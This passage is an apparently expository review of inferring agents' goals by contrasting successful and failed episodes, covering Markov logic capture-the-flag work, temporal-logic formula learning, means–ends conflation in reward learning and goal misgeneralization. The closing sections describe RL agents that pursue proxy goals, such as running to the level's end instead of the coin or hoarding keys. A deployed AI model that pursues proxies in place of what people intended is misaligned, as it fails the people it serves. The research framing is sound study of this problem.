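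Most of the copied rules survive, including the one requiring a rescuer to be on the same team as the captive, though the soft rules have new weights. In one training run, the copy of S4 that predicts a failed capture when opponents meet received a weight of 11.2. The corresponding rule for failed freeings received 1.48, which makes a world about 4.4 times as probable. The copy of S6 that would have made failed captures rare received a weight of almost exactly zero, which is unsurprising because failed captures were five times as common as successful ones.

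Sadilek and Kautz say that the extended theory must also fit the successes, because the seed rules already did. The seed rules do fit them, but step 2 can also produce mixed rules, such as "if a captures b, then b is nearly captured a second later". Only a successful capture can show that this rule is false. The 2010 paper describes testing the rules against successes and failures together, which would expose the false rule. The 2012 algorithm tests them only against failures, so it would have to avoid producing such rules.

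### Four versions of rule H8

Under rule H8 of the seed theory, if a player is captured now and still captured a second later, he is in the same cell at both times. The program can replace either or both occurrences of "captured" with "nearly captured", which gives four versions of the rule, counting the original. In all four, the player stays in the same cell.

| State now | State a second later | Result | Reason given |
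|---|---|---|---|
| nearly captured | nearly captured | removed | Players who escape capture keep moving |
| captured | nearly captured | kept | A captive stays put if someone tries to capture him again |
| nearly captured | captured | kept | If a capture follows straight after a failed attempt, the player stays put |
| captured | captured | kept | This is the original rule |

One of the sample failures in the 2012 paper rules out the version in the top row. Player 4 catches up with player 5 in cell 34 at second 2. Player 5 counts as nearly captured both then and at second 3, so this version requires him to be in cell 34 at second 3, but he is in cell 7. The original rule still holds in this example because nobody captured player 5, and an if–then statement counts as true whenever its "if" part is false.

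The reason given for the second row is odd. The program learned a rule that a player is nearly captured exactly when he is free. A captive whom someone tries to capture again is not free, so under this rule he can't be nearly captured. This version of H8 instead applies to a player whom a teammate has just freed, and it keeps him in his cell for one more second. This doesn't affect the version that the program removed.

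Without that version, the extended theory allows nearly captured players to move around while captured players stay still. Sadilek and Kautz conclude that the program found the key difference between a successful and a failed capture, and that this difference corresponds directly to the goal of stopping the opponent from moving.

The program also removed other rules. The examples that Sadilek and Kautz print include two copies of H5. One would have made "nearly captured" and "free" mutually exclusive, although they go together. The other would have done the same for "captured" and the state that follows a failed freeing. These rules are not goals. They are in the difference set because of how the program names its states, so a person has to look through the set and pick out the rule about staying put, which the paper prints in bold.

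The printed examples don't include a removed rule that would serve as the goal of freeing. The text says only that the program learned that a player stays still after a failed attempt to free him. An obvious candidate for the removed rule is the copy of H2 that predicts a player will be free a second after a failed freeing, since every failed freeing contradicts it. By the same reasoning, the program should also remove the copy of H3 that predicts a player will be captured a second after a failed capture. If it does, the difference set for capturing would contain both "the opponent is captured" and "the opponent stays put".

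### Searching for the rules to remove

Algorithm 2 carries out the third step of Algorithm 1. It first sets aside the soft rules, because an example can break a soft rule without refuting it, so a condition can enter the difference set only if someone has written it as a hard rule. For instance, a player's preference for capturing opponents near the flag would be expressed through weights, and the program would never return it as part of the goal.

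The program then tests whether all the hard rules together are consistent with the failed examples. If they are, it returns an empty set. Otherwise it takes out one rule, tests the rest, puts the rule back and tries another. If removing one rule is never enough, it tries removing each pair of rules, then each group of three, and so on. It stops at the first group whose removal restores consistency, so no smaller group would work.

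For each test, the program turns the rules into a long list of true-or-false statements by writing out every instance of every rule for the players, cells and times that appear in the failed examples. It adds the facts recorded in the examples and passes the list to a satisfiability solver, which looks for a way to make all the statements true at once. Suppose a rule requires everything with property p to have property q, and an example contains an object with p but without q. No assignment can make both the rule and these facts true, so the solver reports a contradiction.

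Removing one rule may not be enough, because failures can break several. In *Modeling Success, Failure, and Intent of Multi-Agent Activities Under Severe Noise*, a book-chapter version of the work, Sadilek and Kautz give an example with two copied rules about freeing. Under the first, the teammate in a failed freeing is a captive at the time of the attempt, and under the second, he is free a second later. If one failed example contradicts the first rule and another contradicts the second, the program has to remove both.

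This alone wouldn't require testing rules in groups, since the program could find both offenders by checking each rule separately. The 2012 paper has a better example, in which two rules are each consistent with the data but contradict it together:

f₁ = ¬a ∨ b
f₂ = ¬b ∨ c
Data: a is true, c is false

In the kitchen example, let a stand for "he reaches the cupboard", b for "the door opens" and c for "he gets the tin". f₁ is a door rule (if he reaches the cupboard, the door opens) and f₂ is a tin rule (if the door opens, he gets the tin). The observer sees the person reach the cupboard and come away without the tin, but the person's back hides the door. The door rule could be true if the door opened and the tin was out of reach, and the tin rule could be true if the door was stuck. They can't both be true, because then he would have the tin.

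Removing either rule restores consistency, so there are two equally small difference sets. The program returns whichever it tries first, although one corresponds to the early failure and the other to the late one. Sadilek and Kautz experimented with a version that shows the user several possible removals, animates what each would mean for the game, and lets the user choose. For captures and freeings, they found that the smallest removal was also the best, so they did not need to ask the user.

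The hidden door also shows that the program does not match the paper's definition of compatibility. Sadilek and Kautz define a rule as compatible with the failed examples if the examples *entail* it, meaning that the rule is true however the unknown facts turn out. The program instead tests whether the rules and the examples are *satisfiable* together, meaning that at least one way of filling in the unknown facts makes them all true. Both kitchen rules are incompatible with what the observer saw under the definition, since either might be false, but the program needs to remove only one of them to satisfy its test.

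The two are equivalent in the capture-the-flag data. According to a footnote in the book chapter, each example specifies every relevant fact. A rule is therefore either true or false of an example, and the difference set is every hard rule that at least one failed example breaks. The 2012 paper acknowledges that the program could have checked the rules one by one.

The examples are complete partly because Sadilek and Kautz treat any fact not listed in an example as false. This is safe when people have labelled everything that matters, but it can mislead when something is hidden. In the kitchen, a door would count as shut if nobody saw it open. The program would remove the door rule every time, even when the door had opened and the tin was out of reach.

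Checking rules separately takes far fewer tests than trying groups of them. Suppose a theory has 30 hard rules and the program has to remove five. Checking each rule separately takes 30 tests. Trying every group of up to five takes as many as 174,437, and in the worst case the number doubles with every rule added to the theory. No known method solves satisfiability problems quickly in all cases, although the solver finished each test on the game data within tenths of a second. At a tenth of a second per test, the group search could take nearly five hours.

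### What the program recognised

The four games contained many more failed captures than anything else, and very few freeings of either kind.

| | Successful captures | Failed captures | Successful freeings | Failed freeings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | 2 | 15 | 2 | 1 |
| Game 2 | 2 | 34 | 2 | 1 |
| Game 3 | 6 | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| Game 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 13 | 65 | 5 | 4 |

Sadilek and Kautz again trained the program on three games at a time and tested it on the fourth. When they tested it on game 3, the program had only two examples of failed freeing to learn from.

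The next table gives the results for the extended theory. Precision is the share of reported events that were real, recall is the share of real events that the program reported, and F1 combines the two into a single score with a maximum of 1. The last column gives the F1 of a simple baseline program.

| Event | Precision | Recall | F1 | Baseline F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful capture | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.15 |
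| Failed capture | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| Successful freeing | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.04 |
| Failed freeing | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.06 |

The extended theory did significantly better than the baseline on all four kinds of event. Its main error was reporting one failed capture as several in a row. The scores are good for such noisy data, but the recall of 0.75 for failed freeings is based on only four events, of which the program found three.

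The baseline assigned each reading to a cell and then looked for opponents who met on the right territory. It reported a failed capture if the player on enemy territory later moved away without a teammate nearby, and a successful one otherwise. Sadilek and Kautz had built the distinction between success and failure into the baseline, while their own program had to find it. The baseline still did badly because it treated every apparent meeting as real. The extended theory's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from handling noise and using the whole game to interpret each event.

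Sadilek and Kautz also tested whether learning about failures helps the program recognise successes. The extended theory found 16 of the 18 successful captures and freeings, compared with 14 for the theory of success alone, a gain of one capture and one freeing. The 2010 paper calls the improvement significant, but the fuller analysis in 2012 gives a p-value of 0.20, meaning that a gain at least this large would occur about one time in five if modelling failures made no difference. The result suggests that adding two new kinds of event did not reduce accuracy, although programs often become less accurate when they have more categories to choose from.

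Sadilek and Kautz also tested the effect of removing rules. They skipped steps 3 and 4 of Algorithm 1 and kept the contradicted rules as soft ones, so that the program could adjust their weights. Recognition was not significantly different (p = 0.45), but the theory now contained many rules with a mixture of positive and negative weights, which bore little relation to anything in the game and which even an expert would have struggled to interpret.

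Removing rules therefore makes the theory easier to read without making it noticeably more accurate. The recognition scores are also no evidence that the program removes the right rules, since it scores about as well when it removes none. The evidence for the extracted goal is that the rule about staying put looks right to people who know how to play. Sadilek and Kautz ask whether modelling success and failure allows the program to infer goals, and answer with a "resounding 'yes'", though they limit this to capture the flag. They tried the method on two activities in one game, using rules they had written themselves.

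### Later work

There seems to be little later work on this way of extracting goals. Sadilek's doctoral thesis, *Modeling Human Behavior at a Large Scale* (2012), repeats the method and the results from the same four games. The rest of the thesis covers other subjects, including where people will be, who is friends with whom on Twitter and how disease spreads.

Other researchers have used Markov logic to recognise events, the less controversial half of the work. *Probabilistic Complex Event Recognition* lists the 2012 paper among a group of systems for recognising human activities, and notes that many of them rely on domain-specific solutions. It gives more space to systems with general-purpose rules, such as the one in *Probabilistic Event Calculus for Event Recognition* (2012). That system combines Markov logic with the event calculus, a general set of rules for how events cause conditions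 to begin and end. Such rules would save some of the work of writing a seed theory for each new activity.

*Goal Recognition with Markov Logic Networks for Player-Adaptive Games* is the closest work in subject to Sadilek and Kautz's. It infers players' goals in an educational game from their low-level actions and learns its weights from recorded play. Players in such games often explore without a clear goal, which would be a problem for Sadilek and Kautz's method because someone must be able to label each failure with what the player was trying to do.

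## Learning formulas that are true of successes and false of failures

Sadilek and Kautz's program could only pick a goal from rules that someone had already written. Other programs build a formula for the goal from a small vocabulary. They take episodes labelled as successes or failures and look for the shortest formula that is true of every success and false of every failure. Neider and Gavran (2018), in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, developed two algorithms for this problem, mainly to help engineers work out how a system's bad runs differ from its good ones.

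### A language for what happens over time

These programs usually write their formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds a few operators about time to "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬). The observer first chooses some basic statements that are either true or false at each moment. Three are enough for the kitchen: *at* (the person is at the cupboard), *open* (the door is open) and *tin* (the tin is in his hand). The main operators work like this:

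- F tin, "eventually tin": he holds the tin now or at some later moment
- G ¬open, "always not open": the door is shut now and stays shut to the end
- ¬open U at, "not open until at": he reaches the cupboard at some moment, and the door is shut at every moment before that
- X at, "next at": he is at the cupboard one step from now

A formula is true of an episode if it holds at the first moment, so "tin" with no operator means that he starts out holding the tin. LTL can also describe order. For example, F(open ∧ F tin) means that the door is open at some moment and he has the tin then or later.

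### What each failure rules out

Suppose the observer is considering three possible goals: reaching the cupboard, opening the door and getting the tin.

| Formula | Success | Late failure | Early failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| F at | true | true | true |
| F open | true | true | false |
| F tin | true | false | false |

All three formulas are true of the success. In the late failure, the person opened the door but could not reach the tin, so "eventually at" and "eventually open" are true of that failure and the observer can rule them out, leaving only "eventually tin". In the early failure, the door was stuck, which rules out only "eventually at". An observer who has already seen the late failure learns nothing more from the early one.

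More generally, suppose a success goes through n stages in a fixed order, and the candidate goals are "eventually stage 1", "eventually stage 2" and so on. An attempt that fails after stage k rules out the first k candidates and leaves n − k, so attempts that get further before failing rule out more goals.

This reasoning relies heavily on the labels, because someone who only wanted the door open could have produced the same states as the late failure, and his episode would have been a success.

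The inference also depends on which formulas the observer allows. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples* (2026) studies when a finite set of labelled examples singles out one formula from a given class. Here, the success and the late failure single out "eventually tin" (F tin) among formulas with at most two parts, counting each statement and each operator as a part. If the observer allows longer formulas, F(open ∧ F tin) also fits both examples.

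### Breaking a tie

Choosing the shorter formula selects F tin in that last case, because it has two parts and F(open ∧ F tin) has five. But if an observer has seen only the success and the early failure, "eventually open" and "eventually tin" both fit and are equally short. Neider and Gavran's algorithm doesn't rank formulas of the same length, so it may return either, though a user can ask it for more formulas that fit.

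A prior, the probabilities assigned before seeing the episodes, can break the tie. If the observer thinks people are three times as likely to want a tin as an open door, and both formulas fit perfectly, the tin is still three times as likely afterwards.

Another option is the *size principle*, which *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020) uses to learn tasks from demonstrations. If two hypotheses fit the data, the more restrictive one gets the higher likelihood. Nobody can take the tin through a shut door, so the principle favours getting the tin as the goal because it is more restrictive than opening the door. But if the person happened to use his left hand every time, the principle would also favour "eventually the tin is in his left hand".

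### How a computer finds the formula

Neider and Gavran's first algorithm checks whether any formula with one part fits the episodes, then any with two parts, and so on, so the first formula it finds is as short as possible. Each check is a satisfiability problem, like those in the capture-the-flag program. The algorithm gives the solver three kinds of constraint:

1. The parts must form a proper formula. Each part is one basic statement or one operator, and each operator applies to earlier parts.
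2. Every part must have the right truth value at every moment of every episode. For example, F tin holds at a moment exactly when *tin* holds then or later.
3. The whole formula must hold at the first moment of each success and not at the first moment of any failure.

No one-part formula works for the success and the late failure, because all three basic statements are false when the success begins. With two parts, the solver can make the first part *tin* and the second F.

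Without a preference for short formulas, a program could easily separate the successes from the failures by describing where each success first differs from each failure and combining the descriptions. The resulting formula would only restate the data.

Neider and Gavran tested the algorithm on 192 artificial samples, and it often ran out of time when a sample had more than about 2,000 recorded moments. Their second algorithm finds formulas for small subsets of the episodes and combines them in a decision tree. With its default settings it never ran out of time, but its formulas were on average 1.41 times as long as the first algorithm's.

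They also applied the first algorithm to a protocol that computers use to elect a leader. Given 20 runs in which the computers committed to different leaders and 20 in which they agreed, it found that computer 1 had received no message from computer 2 before committing. This is a useful diagnosis of what went wrong, but it isn't a goal.

Camacho and McIlraith (2019), in *Learning Interpretable Models Expressed in Linear Temporal Logic*, also used a satisfiability solver, but for episodes that end, whereas Neider and Gavran had assumed systems that run forever. Camacho and McIlraith's program learned "p until q" from seven examples, while a standard method that learns a state machine instead of a formula would need 22 to identify the same behaviour. However, the examples came from an oracle that had the correct formula and answered each wrong guess with a counterexample, and people's failures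 are rarely so well suited to correcting a wrong guess.

In another test, Camacho and McIlraith generated plans for a factory that had to ship five orders. The plans followed four behaviours, each of which shipped the orders in a different sequence. The program learned to tell one behaviour from the others, often with a formula of only three parts. One formula with a perfect score was roughly "order 5 is not shipped until a certain number of stacks are available", which does not describe the sequence that defined the target behaviour.

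Learning such a formula is hard in general. Bordais, Neider and Roy (2023), in *Learning Temporal Properties is NP-hard*, showed how to turn any satisfiability problem into a formula-learning problem, so a fast method for learning formulas would also solve satisfiability quickly. According to *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples*, learning a formula is also NP-complete for almost all the standard restricted versions of LTL.

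Programs that learn these formulas have still become much faster. *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2025) introduces a tool called Bolt and a collection of more than 15,000 test problems. Bolt was over 100 times as fast as earlier tools on 70% of the problems, and its formulas were at least as short on 98%. It lists formulas of up to about eight parts and, if none fits, looks for a way to join them with "and" and "or".

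To save memory, Bolt keeps only one of any group of formulas that have the same truth values throughout the given episodes. This makes sense for finding a formula that fits, but it can hide ambiguity about the agent's goal. "Eventually open" and "eventually tin" are both true at every moment of the success and false at every moment of the early failure, so Bolt would discard one of them without reporting that both fit.

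### Mistakes in the labels and in the record

One wrong label can change which formula the program returns. If the observer mistakes the late failure for a success and labels the early failure correctly, "eventually tin" no longer fits and "eventually open" becomes the shortest formula that does. With more episodes, a wrong label may instead lead the program to return a long formula that treats the mislabeled episode as a special case.

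*Learning Temporal Logic Properties* (2022) describes methods for data in which some labels are wrong. The user sets the largest share of episodes that the formula may get wrong, and the program finds the shortest formula within that limit. If the limit is too high, the formula can be useless. Suppose the observer labels all three kitchen visits correctly but allows one error in three. The one-part formula "tin", which is true only if the agent starts with the tin in his hand, is then acceptable. He never does, so the formula is false of all three visits and wrong only about the success.

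*Bayesian Inference of Linear Temporal Logic Specifications for Contrastive Explanations* (Kim, Muise and colleagues, 2019) uses probabilities instead of a fixed limit. Its program, BayesLTL, chooses from seven templates, such as "always p", "eventually p" and "p until q", and can join several conditions from the same template with "and". The prior favours formulas with fewer conditions, and the user can make particular templates or statements more likely. Each episode a formula classifies correctly multiplies its likelihood by 0.99, and each error multiplies it by 0.01. The program searches by adding and removing conditions at random, keeping changes more often when they raise the probability.

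Kim and colleagues tested BayesLTL on 360 problems from six planning domains, each with 20 episodes that satisfied a hidden formula and 20 that did not. BayesLTL took less than five seconds per problem, and its formulas classified between 94% and 100% of episodes correctly on average, depending on the problem set. Neider and Gavran's program did not finish within five minutes on 202 of the 360 problems. The comparison favours BayesLTL because the hidden formulas came from the same seven templates that it searches, while the other program had to search all possible formulas.

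BayesLTL also worked well with wrong labels. When Kim and colleagues swapped 25% of the episodes between the two sets, its formulas were still over 90% accurate on the original labels. Accuracy fell sharply when they swapped more than 40%. The older program found no formula when 10% or more of the labels were wrong.

The program usually found many formulas, averaging more than 100 on one set of problems. Kim and colleagues see this as an advantage because a person can choose the most interesting ones, but an observer who wants to know the goal is left with a long list. Some of the ties resemble the one in the kitchen example. If a robot has to hold a block before putting it on a table, "eventually holding the block" and "eventually the block is on the table" may fit equally well.

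In a more realistic test, an expert sorted 24 simulated air battles into 16 successes and 8 failures. BayesLTL found ten formulas that each classified 23 of the 24 battles correctly. One was that friendly losses always stay below 25% and nobody ever shoots the strike aircraft. The expert found the formulas sensible, but the perfect formula combined conditions from different templates, so BayesLTL could not have produced it.

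The record of an episode can also be wrong. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) replaces each episode with the set of all episodes that differ from it in at most a given number of facts. The formula has to fit at least one member of each set. In the kitchen example, allowing one error would make "eventually open" a candidate again, because the late failure shows the door open at only one moment and that observation might be the mistake.

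Fahim and colleagues tested their program on ten small cases, and it never recovered the true formula exactly. In four cases, the true rule was that whenever a room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning is on at the next step. In three of those four, the program returned "whenever the air conditioning is on, the room is occupied", which reverses the rule and leaves out the heat. Fahim and colleagues judged the program's formulas closer to the truth overall than those of earlier programs, but called the results preliminary.

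### Learning from successes alone

Failures can be hard to collect, particularly when they would involve injured patients or pedestrians. But if an observer has only successes, the shortest formula that fits is "true", which holds for every possible episode. In *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022) therefore look for a formula that allows as few other episodes as possible. They also limit its length, since otherwise the best formula would just list the observed successes.

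Their program searches by generating its own negative examples, which are episodes that one candidate formula allows and another doesn't. No agent produced these episodes, so they aren't failed attempts or negative demonstrations, and they give no evidence of any agent's goal.

With a limit of two parts, the success in the kitchen leaves several formulas tied, including "eventually tin", "eventually open" and "next at". "Eventually open" is tied with "eventually tin" because the program has no model of the kitchen that places the tin behind the door. "Next at" fits because the person happened to reach the cupboard in one step. Either failure would have ruled it out, since he also reached the cupboard in one step both of those times. Gold showed in 1967 that no method can be sure of eventually identifying every formula of this kind from positive examples alone, a result that Roy and colleagues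 acknowledge.

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, take a different approach. They ask how much more often the demonstrator satisfies a formula than someone acting at random would. If p is the share of N episodes that satisfy the formula and q is the chance that random actions would satisfy it, the formula's weight is

exp( N · [ p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ] )

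and it is zero if p is less than q. "True" gets a weight of only 1, because random actions always satisfy it. Suppose that random actions would get someone to the cupboard half the time, open the door one time in 10 and get the tin one time in 100. After a single success, the weights are 2 for "eventually at", 10 for "eventually open" and 100 for "eventually tin". To calculate q, however, the observer needs a model of how actions change the world, which Roy's and Neider's programs do without.

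Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot that already had rules to recharge and to avoid lava. The program correctly inferred from five demonstrations and 930 candidate rules that the robot should also dry off before recharging if it was wet. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) presents a later version that adapts a method from inverse reinforcement learning.

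This approach needs no success labels and tolerates some failed demonstrations, but it can lose the information a failure provides. The table shows the weights for all three kitchen visits when they are unlabeled, using the same invented chances.

| Formula | Visits that satisfy it | Chance at random | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| F at | 3 of 3 | 1/2 | 8.0 |
| F open | 2 of 3 | 1/10 | 16.5 |
| F tin | 1 of 3 | 1/100 | 15.1 |

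The door now ranks slightly above the tin. The late failure ruled out "eventually open" when it was labelled, but without the label it counts as evidence for that formula.

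## Whether the difference between success and failure is the goal

Comparing successes with failures yields a condition, such as "he gets the tin" or "the captured player stays put". Sadilek and Kautz take this condition to be the agent's goal, because a success brings about some desired state and a failure doesn't. Their reasoning depends on five premises:

1. The agent had the same goal in every episode.
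2. The success labels are right.
3. The goal condition holds in every success and in no failure.
4. The observer's description of the episodes can express the goal.
5. Nothing else that the description can express separates the successes from the failures.

If all five are true, the conclusion follows, because only the goal separates the successes from the failures. But real episodes almost always differ in more than one way. In the kitchen, both "he gets the tin" and "there is a gap on the shelf where the tin was" separate the success from the two failures. A program biased toward short formulas will choose one of them, but the length of a description has little to do with whether anyone wants what it describes.

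### Goals that change or come in degrees

People's goals can change between episodes without any visible sign. Someone may go to the cupboard for a tin on Monday and go back on Tuesday to see whether the door still sticks. Comparing the two visits would reveal neither goal. Similarly, in some of the 65 failed captures in the capture-the-flag games, the defender may have wanted only to chase an attacker away from the flag, and succeeded. The best safeguard is to compare attempts made close together. Someone who pulls at a stuck door, fetches a screwdriver and pulls again almost certainly wants the same thing both times.

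If the goal is a condition that stays the same and the labels are right, the condition will hold in every success and in no failure. But many goals, such as getting home quickly, are matters of degree, so somebody has to choose a threshold for success. Arghal and colleagues stopped their language model's runs through a grid once it had taken one and a half times as many steps as the shortest route needed, so a run that would have arrived one step later counted as a failure. Comparing that run with a success would reveal the step limit but nothing about the model's goal. An observer can avoid setting a threshold by ranking episodes from better to worse, though this takes finer judgement than labelling each one a success or a failure.

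A gap in the observer's vocabulary can be harder to notice. Suppose the person wants to get the tin without waking the baby, and the records mention fallen glasses but not the baby. The program may return "he gets the tin and no glass falls", which separates successes from failures until a slammed door wakes the baby. If nothing in the records fits, the program will return a very long formula or none, which is at least a sign that the observer should record something else.

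### The circularity objection

An observer who calls an episode a failure seems to already know what the agent was trying to do, which would leave nothing to infer. This is a fair objection to Sadilek and Kautz's experiment, because their program received each failed example labeled as a failed capture or freeing.

One reply is that people can recognise success without being able to define it, much as they can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without knowing which rule it breaks. Sadilek and Kautz point out that people find it much easier to provide or check examples than to modify a model. When people write rules, they tend to leave out what seems too obvious to mention, such as that nobody can be in ten places at once. On this view, comparing successes with failures turns what a judge can recognise into an explicit rule.

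Such a rule is useful, but it describes what the judge counts as success. If the judge thinks the person came for the tin when he came for the jar beside it, even a flawless comparison will produce the rule "he gets the tin".

The objection has less force when the labels are based on the agent's own reactions. When G met the two attackers in capture the flag, he kept chasing L and left M standing. An observer who didn't know the game could still infer that G had not yet got what he wanted from L. The observer wouldn't know what that was, but could look for it by comparing G's successes with his failures.

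### Causes and by-products

Whatever caused a failure also distinguishes it from a success. The door moved freely in the successful visit and stuck in the early failure, but the person did not go to the kitchen so that the door would move freely. Comparing successes with failures could give a similarly wrong answer for Arghal and colleagues' language model, which chose the best move less often on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Its failures probably cluster on those grids, so the comparison might identify "the grid has few walls" as the goal.

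Timing helps to rule out causes. An obstacle is often there from the start, whereas a goal is usually achieved later, so an observer can discard conditions that already held when the episode began. This rules out the free-moving door and the lack of walls, but also any goal of keeping things as they are, such as letting the baby sleep. It doesn't rule out by-products, which come about during the episode just as goals do.

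People can easily mistake a by-product for a goal. *Control blindness* (Willett, Marken and colleagues, 2017) describes a study in which viewers watched a 32-second video of two people at a whiteboard, each holding a pen inside one loop of a knotted rubber band. The person on the left had a secret instruction to keep the knot over a dot, so he had to move his pen whenever the person on the right moved his. His pen left a trail that looked a bit like two kangaroos boxing. None of the 102 people in the first study guessed the instruction. In an online study, 26 of 203 did. Wrong guesses included drawing a horse or a map of Crete. Telling people to watch the knot made no clear difference, with 5 of 40 guessing correctly, compared with 4 of 39 who were told to watch the pen.

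A judge who thought the man's goal was to draw kangaroos would label each run by the quality of the drawing. With correct labels, comparing several runs would rule out that goal, because the trail would change whenever the other person moved differently. Some viewers also guessed that his goal was to do the opposite of the other person. The comparison would not rule this out, because the knot stays over the dot only when the two pens make roughly equal and opposite movements. To distinguish this goal from keeping the knot over the dot, someone would have to move the dot and see whether the knot followed.

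Staying put, which Sadilek and Kautz single out as the goal of capturing, may also be a by-product. The removal of the rule about staying put is weak evidence that it is the goal, since a single failed capture that breaks a rule is enough to remove that rule. The removal shows that a nearly captured player moved away at least once. If other players stood still to catch their breath after escaping, staying put also occurs in some failures and doesn't separate them from the successes.

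Standing still is also a sign of having been captured, so an observer could use it to tell that G had caught M. Suppose an attacker twists his ankle near the flag and can't move. A defender who wanted to capture him would still tag him, but one who only wanted him to stay put would not. The best defence of Sadilek and Kautz is that capturing has little point apart from its effects, since nobody would bother to tag an opponent who could keep running afterwards. But this means that defenders want captures because they immobilise attackers, and they want attackers immobilised to keep them away from the flag.

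### Means and ends

A player captures opponents to help his team win. Comparing successful captures with failed ones can't reveal this, because each episode ends long before anyone wins. The comparison is still enough for an observer who only wants to know what the player was trying to do at that moment, which was to capture someone. Missing the larger goal matters more when somebody acts on the answer.

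*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream while an AI assistant watches. If she likes vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them but wants to be healthy, it should look for healthier ice cream.

They distinguish a state's *reward*, which is how much the person wants it for itself, from its *value*, which also counts what it is likely to lead to. Mistaking a means for an end amounts to mixing value into the reward. They define this mixing, which they call conflation, by

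c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)·r + β·V*

Here r is the true reward, r̂ is the observer's estimate and V* is the value under the best policy. The constants c (which is positive) and k only rescale and shift the numbers, without changing what scores higher. The degree of conflation, β, is above 0 and at most 1. When β is 1, the estimate reflects only V*.

Even a slight mixture can do great harm. In Marklund and colleagues' example, an agent waits in a common state until it gets a chance to move to a means. It can then stay at the means indefinitely or go on to the end, after which it returns to the common state. If the agent has a 1 in 100 chance of leaving the common state at each step, a full round through the means and the end takes 102 steps on average.

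| | Waiting | Means | End | Average per step if it goes on to the end | Average per step if it stays at the means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −1 | 100 | 0.97 | −1 |
| Mistaken reward | 0 | 5 | 100 | 1.03 | 5 |

Although the mistaken reward is still much higher at the end than at the means, the agent can collect 5 at every step by staying at the means, but it reaches the end only about once in 102 steps. An agent that maximises the mistaken reward therefore stays at the means forever, which is the worst it can do by the true reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of conflation leads to this result if the end is rewarding enough and the wait is long enough. The proof covers only this three-state example, though they expect similar problems wherever ends are hard to revisit and means are easy to stay at.

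A common way of learning rewards produces this kind of mixture of reward and value. People choose between short clips of behaviour, and a program fits a reward function to their choices, assuming that they judge each clip only by what happens in it. Marklund and colleagues assume that people also consider the reward they expect to follow from the clip's last state. They prove that if each comparison is between two single steps from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states, then with unlimited data the program recovers value rather than reward. Longer clips give a mixture of the two.

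Success labels can go wrong in the same way. A judge might mark a visit as a success when the door opens, because the tin usually follows. An episode like the late failure, where the agent achieves the means but not the end, can distinguish the means from the end only if its label reflects the agent's view and not the judge's.

An observer also can't assume that something useful is only a means. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a program by reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error to get more reward. The program earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys. The researchers then provided twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The program nevertheless went out of its way to collect all the keys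 before opening the last chest, as if collecting them were a goal in itself.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues also trained a program on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points, and nothing else earned any. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and the program learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the program generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

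Comparing successes and failures from the training levels would not have predicted this. When the character succeeded, it reached the coin, the wall and the far right, and when it failed, it died or got stuck before reaching any of them. The labels were right and the vocabulary could have included all three conditions, but the conditions always occurred together. The researchers separated two of them by making the wall permeable. The character ran straight through the wall all 114 times it got there, which suggests that it was moving right rather than heading for the wall. But the part of the program that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so even examining the program's internals could have suggested a different goal.

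Counting coins in the new levels could also mislead an observer. In a follow-up study, *CoinRun* (2023), a program trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13% of levels where the coin was no longer at the end. A baseline program got it in 55.50%, and the trained program may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. If an observer labelled these runs by whether the character got the coin, "gets the coin" would separate the successes from the failures perfectly. It would still be the wrong goal, because the program mostly ran into coins by accident.

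Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that the program stays competent in a new situation but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. To distinguish this from incompetence, they compared how well each run matched a goal-seeking agent with how well it matched a fixed policy that has no goal. On a small grid, the probability of being goal-seeking was 0.9999 for a program that went to the goal's old position and 0.07 for one that got lost when its starting point changed. Their definition also requires low reward in the new situation, but as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes, they don't formally define what counts as low, so someone still has to decide what counts as failing.

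More varied training often helps. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels made the program much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level, and the program learned to find them anywhere. But the variation has to separate the intended goal from whatever usually accompanies it. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues let a piece of cheese appear anywhere within a region in the top right corner, and the program kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

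*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why rare exceptions may not be enough. It calls a situation *distinguishing* if a policy that is best for the wrong goal can do badly by the right one. Suppose total reward is always between 0 and 1, and a fraction α of training situations are distinguishing. A program that pursues the wrong goal everywhere then loses at most α on average, so it can pass training that tolerates a shortfall of ε if α is no larger than ε. An observer who allows for wrong labels runs the same risk. If he tolerates one wrong label in 20, and the coin is away from the wall in fewer than one run in 20, he won't rule out "reaches the wall" as the goal.

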